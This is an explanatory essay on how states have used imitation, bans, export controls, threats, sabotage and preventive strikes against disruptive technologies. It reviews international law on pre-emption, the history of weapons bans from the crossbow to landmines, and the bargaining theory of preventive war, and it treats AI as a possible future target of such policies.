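# How States Use Bans and Threats of Force Against Disruptive Technologies

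## What can a state do about a technology that threatens it?

A disruptive technology is one that could upset the balance of power between states or the political order within one. The crossbow alarmed medieval rulers because a common soldier could quickly learn to kill an armoured knight with it. Nuclear weapons alarmed governments that lacked them, and artificial intelligence (AI) now alarms some governments in much the same way. States have responded to such technologies by copying them, outlawing them, bargaining over them, keeping the parts from rivals and, on a few occasions, bombing sites where rivals were building them.

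### From imitation to attack

Roughly in order of severity, the options are these:

1. Adopt the technology, or race to stay ahead in it. The Soviet Union answered the American atomic bomb by building its own, which it tested in 1949.
2. Ban it at home. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept firearms under tight restriction for about 250 years.
3. Agree a ban with other states. In 1995 governments adopted a treaty protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently.
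4. Deny rivals the inputs. Members of the Australia Group, an informal club that dates from 1985, limit exports that could help a buyer make chemical or biological weapons.
5. Threaten. In 1962 the United States put a naval quarantine around Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union take its nuclear missiles off the island.
6. Sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010.
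7. Attack. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad.

A state can use several of these options at once, and it can skip the mild ones. Racing comes first on the list because it does no direct harm to anyone, but it may still be dangerous. Rivals are in an arms race when they rapidly expand or improve their weapons in response to each other. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races end in war.

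A prohibition is a legal ban on making, holding, transferring or using a technology. One state can enact it alone, or several can do so by treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) classifies international agreements by the stage at which they apply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to block access to the underlying technology. The landmine ban outlaws developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon, but doesn't restrict the underlying technology. Other agreements only cap the number of weapons a state may have in peacetime, or restrict how armies use them in war.

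Denying inputs usually means export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or know-how can go to foreigners. Their great practical advantage is that the target doesn't have to agree to anything, but they work only as long as the controlling states make something the target can't get elsewhere.

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another party from doing something, while compellence is a threat meant to make it do something, such as stop or dismantle a programme. A government can give in to deterrence without anyone knowing, because it carries on as before, but giving in to compellence requires visible action, such as shutting a plant or shipping missiles home. The distinction blurs when a technology is under development, because a rival that is already building it can obey a warning not to finish only by stopping work. A state can press such a demand through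 brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk of disaster step by step so that the other side yields first.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Attacks on a rival's technology are also of two kinds, and most lawyers' view of whether an attack is legal depends on which kind it is. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, when no attack by that rival is near. States attack preventively because they fear that a rival may not keep its promise of good behaviour once it is the stronger side.

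Israel has supplied the standard example of each. In June 1967 it struck first against Egypt. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) still cites that strike as justified, on the ground that Egypt was preparing an imminent, large-scale attack, though some scholars doubt that the circumstances fit the definition of pre-emption. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon and no nuclear attack was imminent. The UN Security Council condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council's record lists the vote as unanimous, so the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for the resolution.

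Genuine pre-emption is rare. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Preventive wars are more common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give.

Attackers have a motive to call a preventive war pre-emptive. Israel described its joint attack with the United States on Iran in February 2026 as "pre-emptive". Chatham House replied that the two countries had planned it for months, which points to a preventive war. Lawyers also use the terms differently. Chatham House applies "pre-emptive war" to cases where both sides expect a conflict and striking first would bring an advantage. It holds that this too is illegal, and keeps the term "anticipatory self-defence" for lawful strikes. For a strike to qualify, Chatham House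 says, the other side must have both readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it, so a strike that a general would call pre-emptive could still be unlawful.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter sets the basic rule, barring members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. This applies to threatening to bomb a rival's research as well as to bombing it, though people who propose such threats as a deterrent do not always mention this. Domestic bans, treaties and export controls fall outside the article. Lawyers disagree about how much damage covert sabotage must do to count as force.

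The UN Charter permits force in two cases. One is when the Security Council authorises it. Under Articles 39 to 42, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, order measures such as an interruption of trade, and authorise military action if it considers those measures inadequate. These articles don't require an imminent attack, so the Council could in principle approve a purely preventive strike. But Article 27 lets each of the five permanent members veto such a decision, and the duty to abstain from voting in one's own dispute doesn't apply to decisions on force. The Council therefore can't authorise an attack on a programme in the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France unless the target country lets the vote pass.

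The other legal basis for using force is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether a state must wait to be attacked is disputed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, which defends an Israeli first strike, acknowledges that the International Court of Justice read the article narrowly in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. Many governments and scholars hold instead that the word "inherent" brought an older customary right into the Charter, and that this right covers an imminent attack.

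The usual wording of the older right of self-defence comes from a dispute over a small steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathisers were using it to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. A party of Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. In the correspondence that followed, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that a state acting in this way must show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers have since drawn three conditions from his note: necessity, proportionality and imminence. Contemporaries disagreed, often along national lines, about whether the raid met them, and scholars are still divided, according to *The Merits of the Case*, a study of the dispute.

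A UN panel took the middle position in 2004. It accepted that a state could strike to stop an imminent attack and urged the Security Council to consider early action against threats that were "urgent but non-imminent", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*. The panel declined to widen Article 51, according to RFE/RL. Under this approach, a state that fears a rival's future weapon should take its case to the Council.

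Preventive self-defence has few defenders. According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic said that most international lawyers find it "legally untenable". In a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, international law scholars rejected it as a basis for the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at Amsterdam, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that if a state may strike to prevent an attack that might come at some indeterminate date, self-defence becomes virtually the same as preventive war and Article 2(4)'s ban on force covers very little. State practice has not created a new right to destroy weapons programmes either. Governments generally judged the Osirak raid unlawful, and their muted response when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 did not amount to legal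 acceptance. Lawyers treat the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which states may not opt out of, so an exception would need the agreement of nearly every state. Chatham House also warns that a right to strike first in an expected war gives each side a reason to start it.

The dissenters mostly argue about what "imminent" means. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a Duke University blog post, treats imminence as a question of opportunity. It relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. Most of the manual's contributors rejected a strict test of time and took note of a "last feasible window of opportunity". On this view, a state may act if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself when the attack comes. A 2016 Obama administration report lists similar factors, including the likely scale of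 the attack and the chance of a later opportunity to stop it.

A state that knows an attack is coming shouldn't have to wait until its defences are useless. But the argument assumes that an attack is coming, and with a new technology that is usually in doubt. The post quotes the American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, saying that within about a year or a year and a half Iran would have crossed a "line of immunity", with too many missiles and drones for anyone to act against it. That forecast of Iran's strength may be a reason to act soon, but it isn't evidence that Iran will attack. Attacking Iran on those grounds alone is hard to distinguish from prevention as defined above. Gill would accept some loosening of the time limit, but he still asks for persuasive evidence that the adversary can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and has taken concrete steps towards one, and that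 no other option would stop it. The Duke post argues separately that Iran and the United States have been in an armed conflict for decades, so no fresh justification is needed. That argument doesn't apply to two powers at peace.

It is less clear how much the law restrains states. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) found a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack of February 2026 exceeded Article 51, but also found that many states reacted mildly or even supportively. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security. Gill accepts that governments sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force, and he names the Cuban quarantine and the 2007 raid on Syria as possible examples. In his view, they do so only when negotiation was virtually hopeless and the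 force went no further than the emergency required.

### Uncertain value and civilian uses

A government usually has to choose among these responses before anyone knows what the technology is worth. CNAS points out that a weapon is easier to give up before an army depends on it and officials have built careers around it, but that states hesitate to renounce something that might prove decisive. They also may not grasp how terrible a weapon is until somebody uses it, as happened with poison gas and nuclear weapons. Drafters of bans also guess wrong about the form a weapon will take. The delegates who outlawed gas-filled projectiles at The Hague in 1899 did not think to include gas released from canisters, which Germany later used.

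The same uncertainty is more dangerous for a state considering force. Waiting lets it learn more about a rival's programme but makes the programme harder to stop, while striking early may destroy something that would have come to nothing. By one estimate, states have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This suggests that an early programme is a poor predictor of a finished bomb, but because some states gave up under outside pressure, it doesn't show that waiting is always the better choice.

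With AI, it is also unclear what exactly a state would be banning or attacking. The feared technology is usually called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Neither definition refers to a weapon or a particular military effect.

AI is also an extreme case of dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Uranium enrichment is the familiar example of dual use, since the same materials and expertise can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. CNAS compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and likens a pledge of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". It would have been unclear whether such a pledge covered the trucks and merchant steamships that could carry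 troops.

Nearly all of these responses do more harm when a technology has both civilian and military uses. A ban at home gives up the civilian benefits, and an export control costs domestic firms sales. A state that bombs a dual-use plant destroys civilian property based on a guess about its owner's intentions, because the plant itself could often serve either purpose. However, CNAS notes that governments of the industrial age could define submarines and aircraft well enough to restrict their use in war without restricting civilian engines. Where those rules failed, it was because of how navies and air forces actually fought. States may therefore be able to ban one military application even when they cannot ban the whole technology.

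### A selective record

The evidence on how often these responses have worked is lopsided. For bans, CNAS observes that many examples of successful arms control involve weapons that were not particularly effective. If states had little interest in a weapon, its absence from the battlefield is weak evidence that a treaty could prevent the use of a valuable one.

Successful restraint is easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the American hydrogen bomb, had plans for a ten-gigaton weapon, roughly 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Cases like this seldom appear in lists of successful restraint. Even when they do, it is hard to tell why the project ended, since cost, bureaucratic quarrels and fear of the consequences can all stop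 one. In hindsight, people are also tempted to conclude that the weapon would never have worked.

Threats are the hardest of these measures to study. If a government warns a rival in private and the rival quietly drops its plans, there may be no crisis for a historian to examine. Even if the threat is known, the rival might have dropped its plans anyway. Even an air raid can attract little notice. Gill attributes the lack of outcry over the 2007 strike on Syria to secrecy on both sides, since Israel kept quiet about the attack and Syria about a nuclear facility that it had never reported. The threats that historians can study are mostly those that became public, and threats that the target defied are probably overrepresented among them.

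## Which bans on disruptive technologies have held, and why?

Historians have found problems with three stories often cited in debates about whether states can ban a technology: that the Church outlawed the crossbow, that Japan gave up the gun, and that Ottoman sultans kept out the printing press. The weapons treaties since 1868 are better evidence. Armies have mostly not used exploding bullets or blinding lasers, but warring states broke the rules on bombers and submarines in both world wars, and five European states have recently left the treaty banning landmines.

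### Crossbows, guns and printing presses

In 1139 the Catholic Church's Second Lateran Council, held under Pope Innocent II, pronounced an anathema (formal exclusion from the Church) on anyone who practised the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians. The usual explanation, repeated in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, is that the council acted because crossbows caused severe injuries. The decree gives no reason. CNAS favours a political explanation, that the weapon threatened the knights' place in society. It rejects another theory, that contemporaries thought killing from so far away was inhuman, arguing that ordinary bows had a longer range and nobody objected to them. But the canon condemns archers as well as crossbowmen, which contradicts that argument. It also counts somewhat against the political explanation, because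 bows were not new.

The medieval Church's ban on bows and crossbows failed. A Polish study, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, concludes that the ban seems to have had no great effect. Some accounts say that the German king Conrad III condemned crossbows in his lands, but within a few decades they were widely used, and in France they remained the standard archery weapon until guns replaced them. A ruler who obeyed the ban would have weakened himself against neighbours who did not, and the Church could threaten offenders with little besides spiritual penalties.

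Japan is supposed to be the opposite case. The American writer Noel Perrin told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, the gun had proved superior to the sword in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than two centuries. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, Perrin offered the episode as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

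The Tokugawa government controlled guns tightly. In 1607 it ordered all gunsmiths to move to Nagahama and required its permission for every order. From 1609 it paid the smiths a salary whether or not they made guns. It never formally outlawed firearms, and it kept buying a few hundred small ones every other year. At that rate, a century of purchases would have armed about 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai.

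Historians of Japan object to the moral that Perrin drew. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, reports that they widely disparage his book. It quotes Conrad Totman, who wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge, who called Perrin's view "simply wrong" because peace had made guns irrelevant. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* also contrasts the work of Japanese historians with the English-language account. CNAS counts Japan's restrictions among the most successful ever placed on weapons, but largely agrees that peace was the cause, since the shoguns had no serious enemy at home or abroad apart from one brief rebellion in 1637. In England, which did face a serious enemy, Henry VIII forbade guns in 1523 to anyone earning less than 100 pounds a year, but allowed them to every male aged 16 or over when he went to war with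 France in 1543.

Japan's case shows that a secure government can let a weapon fall out of use, but it is little evidence of whether a threatened one would. The arrangement ended soon after an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Tokyo Bay in 1853 and found coastal cannon more than 200 years old.

The Ottomans may never have banned printing, though Sultan Bayezid II is often said to have outlawed it in 1485 and Selim I again in 1515. For *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) searched for the decrees, and her former teacher Blair (2023) describes what she found. Various writers had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees on printing, and neither prohibited it. The 1588 decree forbade Ottoman subjects to stop European booksellers from selling books in Arabic. The 1727 decree authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print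 in Istanbul. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, it lists as many as ten benefits of printing.

Schwartz traced the rumour to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and cited no evidence. About a century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied that there was any ban. Europeans still repeated the story as a sign of Eastern inferiority, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians used it to argue that modernity required limits on religious influence.

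An Ottoman decree banning printing may have existed and been lost, and the state did restrict printing somewhat, since Müteferrika did not have permission to print religious books. But Ayalon notes that printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the century after the 1727 decree, so printers had evidently lacked more than official permission. When the only evidence for a ban is that people did not use a technology, they may not have wanted it.

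### Bullets, balloons and submarines

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, for use against ammunition stores. By 1867 it had a version that would explode in a human body. Russia then invited the European powers to St Petersburg to renounce such bullets. The declaration they signed in 1868 forbade explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams, on the principle that weapons should not "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". The ban applied only to wars between its nineteen parties. Britain had wanted that limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

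Armies have since broken the letter of the declaration by using tracer rounds, grenade projectiles and exploding bullets fired at equipment, all of which can weigh less than 400 grams. But they have not made a practice of using bullets meant to explode inside people, which is what the delegates wanted to prevent.

Governments adopted three more bans at The Hague in 1899. The ban on dropping projectiles from balloons was to last only five years, because delegates expected more accurate, steerable airships soon. When it came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewal. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported an extension because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. The conference renewed the ban, but the powers did not generally ratify the renewal. It also adopted a separate rule against bombarding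 undefended towns "by whatever means". An Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. In the opening weeks of the First World War, a German zeppelin attacked Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing one another's cities.

The ban on gas applied to projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. In April 1915, at Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French and British lines, where it killed or injured 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that canisters were not projectiles. It had already fired gas shells twice, once at the British and once at the Russians, but the chemicals hadn't worked, so the attacks drew little attention. Britain responded with chlorine a few months later, and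 soon both sides were firing gas from artillery and no longer pretended to follow the ban.

Only the third Hague ban, on bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", survived the war. Before the mid-nineteenth century, bullets were typically soft lead and tended to expand on impact anyway (Finabel, 2026). Britain deliberately restored this effect in a bullet from its arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, after complaints that the small wounds from its newer rifles did not stop attackers. Its delegate at The Hague argued that "civilized" soldiers stop fighting when wounded but that a "savage" keeps coming. The other powers had mixed motives, and British commentators suspected, with some evidence, that they mainly wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. Britain accepted the ban by 1907 because the bullet was damaging its reputation. Today most countries treat expanding bullets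 as prohibited in war. The United States never joined the ban and has used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counterterrorism, but has not issued them to its troops generally.

States tried to regulate the use of submarines rather than ban them. Russia had proposed a ban in 1899, but the delegates, who mostly thought of submarines as short-range coastal defences, voted it down. Submarines therefore remained subject to the existing law of the sea, which required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before attacking it and to see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for prisoners.

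German submarines followed the rules at first. Then Britain effectively blockaded Germany in November 1914, and in February 1915 Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines only to stop and search merchant ships. Germany agreed but Britain refused, partly arguing that submarines could not comply. Britain had also armed its merchant ships and privately told their captains to fire on any submarine that showed hostile intent. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a thousand people, including 128 Americans. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines intermittently until January 1917, when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to try to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war that April.

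After the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others answered that the problem was how navies used them. Governments reaffirmed the old rules on attacking merchant ships in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow those rules, but within weeks he was making exceptions because even an unarmed merchant ship could now radio a submarine's position to a British warship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

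### Poison gas and germ weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the wording about projectiles and banned the use of poison gas and, for the first time, bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and keep these weapons. Many declared that they would stop observing the protocol if an enemy used gas first, so it was in effect a promise not to use these weapons first.

The ban on using chemical weapons held between the major powers in the Second World War, all of which had such weapons when the war began, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland that may have been unauthorised. Japan used gas on a small scale in China, which had no chemical weapons. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in the Holocaust, so moral objections do not explain its restraint on the battlefield. Later violators also attacked targets that lacked chemical weapons. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s,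 and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrian civilians.

Two later treaties forbade states to make or stockpile the weapons at all. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The United States had already renounced its own programme, having judged that germs were of limited use on the battlefield. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

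When the Soviet Union signed the convention, it was building a second generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military origin only in 1992. The programme was the most serious peacetime breach of any of these bans, and other members had no means under the treaty of proving it.

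The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provided for inspections by a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By 2022 its inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of members' declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Syria joined the convention and went on using gas. Inspections worked well on arsenals that governments were willing to declare, but they could not stop a member that was prepared to be caught breaking the ban.

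### Blinding lasers and landmines

Blinding lasers are the best-known modern weapon that governments banned before any army used it. Sweden, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began campaigning against them in 1986, when most governments thought the subject was science fiction. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet that compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early the next year, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons of the kind campaigners had warned about. After lobbying from groups such as Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its research.

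The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. It permits dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, so an army can get much the same effect in combat without breaking the ban. No state has fielded a blinding laser, although many could. It is hard to say why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, and CNAS admits that the rationale is odd.

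States at first regulated landmines rather than banning them. A 1980 protocol let armies use mines if they kept them away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored it, and some laid mines to harm civilians. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The forum that oversaw the protocol decided by consensus, so any member could block a ban. Campaigners and sympathetic governments therefore negotiated outside it, and in 1997, in Ottawa, 122 states signed a treaty that bans making, stockpiling, transferring or using antipersonnel mines. By 2022 the treaty had 164 member states, which had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

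The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland and Ukraine talked of leaving as early as 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice of withdrawal. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, and Poland, the last of the five, left in February 2026. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The five left because they feared an invasion by Russia, which the treaty had never bound, and thought mines would help to stop it. They did not accuse another member of cheating.

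### How much states want a ban, and whether they can keep it

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who wrote the CNAS study, explain this record by the desirability and feasibility of a ban, which is most likely to succeed when both are high. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", a term that covers cruel wounds, indiscriminate killing and threats to stability or the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, whether armies can fight without crossing it, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to agree. Only five naval powers had to agree to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example.

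The Second World War allows a fair comparison between gas and the bombing of cities, because the same governments tried to restrain both. By 1939 they knew from experience that gas would not win a war. It had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and it did little to troops with masks. Even Britain's plan for resisting a German invasion called for ordinary explosives on the beaches and reserved gas for enemy-held ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. Using gas would most likely have brought gas attacks in return.

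A ban on gas was also easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a limit so obvious that enemies can settle on it without talking. "No gas" was such a limit, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Governments could keep gas shells in depots under central control, and if one side used them, the other would know at once.

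States also wanted to spare cities from bombing. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians, and when war broke out, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to refrain from it. Germany bombed Warsaw at once, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, forbidding his air force to start the bombing and reserving the decision on any "terror attacks" for himself.

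But the rule allowed attacks on factories, ports and railways, which were mostly in or near cities, and bombers could not hit them accurately. After German aircraft killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam in May 1940 (Allied newspapers reported 30,000), Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany. On 24 August, several German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. Each government thought it was responding to the other's attacks, and nobody had decided that burning cities was now a good idea.

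This comparison supports Scharre and Lamberth well. The wish for restraint was present in both cases, and the main difference was that the rule on bombing was vague and hard to obey. But they list so many factors that one can usually find a few to fit any outcome. The landmine treaty needed the cooperation of many states, had no formal inspections and relied on a complicated definition, which excludes anti-vehicle mines, for instance, even those with devices that kill people who tamper with them. It should have done badly on feasibility, yet it did rather well for 25 years. CNAS's explanation that the drafters put a simple pledge in the text and hid the exceptions in the fine print is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

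### The case for regulating early

Scharre and Lamberth are wary of banning weapons that nobody has used yet. They advise defining such a ban by the weapon's purpose, as the protocol on blinding lasers does, and leaving out technical limits. Later ammunition made the 400-gram limit in the 1868 ban on explosive projectiles obsolete.

Other scholars are more hopeful. Neil Renic, a peace researcher in Hamburg, discussed the question in a seminar at Oxford University, drawing on a project that compares rules adopted before a weapon's first use in battle, while it is still new, and after long use. The case for acting early is that even if a rule fails when armies first test it, later negotiators can build on it.

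Bullets are the best example. The 1868 declaration, which Britain signed, banned exploding bullets because they caused needless suffering. Critics of the dum-dum, an expanding bullet, could say that it broke the spirit of that declaration, and Britain found this hard to answer. A 1980 treaty extended the same principle to weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. On bombing, governments never adopted the code of air warfare that jurists drew up in 1923, but the League of Nations invoked it against the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court cited it in 1963 as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 states agreed on binding rules for air attacks against targets on land.

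A weapon that promises to be useful is not always harder to ban, because its usefulness can give some states a reason to support the ban. If one state is ahead, its rivals may want a ban to take away its advantage, as several powers probably did with the dum-dum bullet. A state with a lot to lose from the weapon may also support a ban, as Britain did when it came round to banning bombing from the air.

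The argument that early bans succeed by laying foundations for later rules defines success too loosely. If a broken rule counts as a foundation, hardly any early ban has failed. The 1977 agreement came 78 years after the first declaration on bombing from balloons, and bombs killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the meantime. The protocol on blinding lasers is the only early ban that clearly worked at the first attempt, and militaries had little to lose by accepting it. Campaigners also can't point to victims of a weapon nobody has used, so the Red Cross made its case against lasers by pointing to soldiers blinded by gas in 1918. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a ban.

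### Usefulness, retaliation, stigma and inspection

There are simpler explanations, and each of them has at least one case that it handles badly.

The bluntest explanation is that states give up only weapons they don't need. This fits blinding lasers, and germ weapons as the Americans saw them. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work CNAS builds on, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether a restriction succeeds. Expanding bullets are harder to explain. Police forces prefer them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through him and hit a bystander, yet armies have mostly done without them for more than a century. One can answer that ordinary bullets serve an army well enough, but this narrows the claim to the weaker one that states won't give up a weapon they can't replace.

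The strongest explanation seems to be that states keep bans on weapons they don't need, and the landmine withdrawals support it. CNAS suggests that after the Cold War many states may have felt they were giving up a weapon they weren't using anyway, and the five that left the treaty did so once they thought they needed mines. This explanation also suggests that bans on disruptive technologies are less likely to hold. Watts finds that powerful states often try to restrain weapons that threaten the existing balance, but rarely succeed. The crossbow, the bomber and the submarine all changed who could defeat whom, and the rules on all three failed. The bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers have held, but those weapons probably would not have changed the result of any war.

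Fear of retaliation explains much about how states have used gas, including why governments that used it usually chose victims who could not respond with gas of their own. It also explains why Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing any German they caught with one. Fear of reprisal restrained British and German bombing for nearly a year, but in 1940 a navigational error set off a round of reprisals that neither government could stop. Retaliation seems to protect a ban only when a violation is unmistakable and unlikely to happen by accident.

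Others emphasize stigma. Ancient Hindu texts condemned poisoned arrows, and in 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of their war, so the modern treaties on chemical and biological weapons drew on an old revulsion. The conference paper *Treaties or taboos?* (2025) looks at expanding bullets in the same way. But medieval princes hired crossbowmen even though the crossbow was heavily stigmatized. The Church declared its use on Christians hateful to God, and artists depicted demons using it. Perhaps only the upper classes felt the disgust. Stigma also seems to have led the Soviet government to hide its biological weapons programme rather than end it.

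An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that the ban on chemical weapons grew stronger when governments added intrusive inspections to near-universal condemnation. The Biological Weapons Convention seems to support this, since it had no inspectors and a large secret violator. Yet the Geneva Protocol also had no inspectors, and it held through most of World War II.

The Geneva Protocol probably held without inspectors because it banned only the use of gas, and an army that is gassed will notice. A state can break a ban on making or keeping a weapon in secret for years, but some weapons are harder to hide than others. Battleships take years to build in open shipyards, and the powers that limited them in 1922 did without formal inspections. Anthrax is easier to hide because it can be grown in an ordinary-looking laboratory. How easily a rival can hide its work therefore matters a great deal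 when a state fears that the rival will possess a technology, and not only that it will use it.

### Giving up a technology without a ban

States have also dropped technologies when no treaty required them to. In the late 1970s, the United States halted plans to deploy neutron bombs in Europe after public protests. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled anti-satellite programmes.

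Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whose book on AI governance is the subject of *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), has compiled a long list of possible cases in which technologies were held back. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a plan for an early kind of internet. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

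Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people assume, even for technologies that looked inevitable at the time. He cautions that many of the cases need more research, and that concern about a technology's dangers seems to have played a part in only a few. Unilateral restraint came more easily where development took a long time and had an uncertain payoff, where it yielded no profitable products along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the idea. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI.

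## Why would a state attack before a rival's new weapon is ready?

A state may attack early because it doubts that its rival will keep a bargain once the new weapon makes the rival stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is a leading explanation of how governments that weigh their options carefully can still end up in a preventive war.

### Why a deal should be possible

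War takes lives and money even from the winner. If the loser had handed over in advance what it was going to lose, both sides would have been better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats this as the central puzzle. An explanation of war has to show both why a state wanted something badly enough to fight for it and why two governments that knew how much they would lose by fighting did not settle beforehand.

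Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability *p*, it will accept any share of the prize above *p* minus its own cost of war. State B will let A have any share below *p* plus B's cost. The gap between these two limits is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage.

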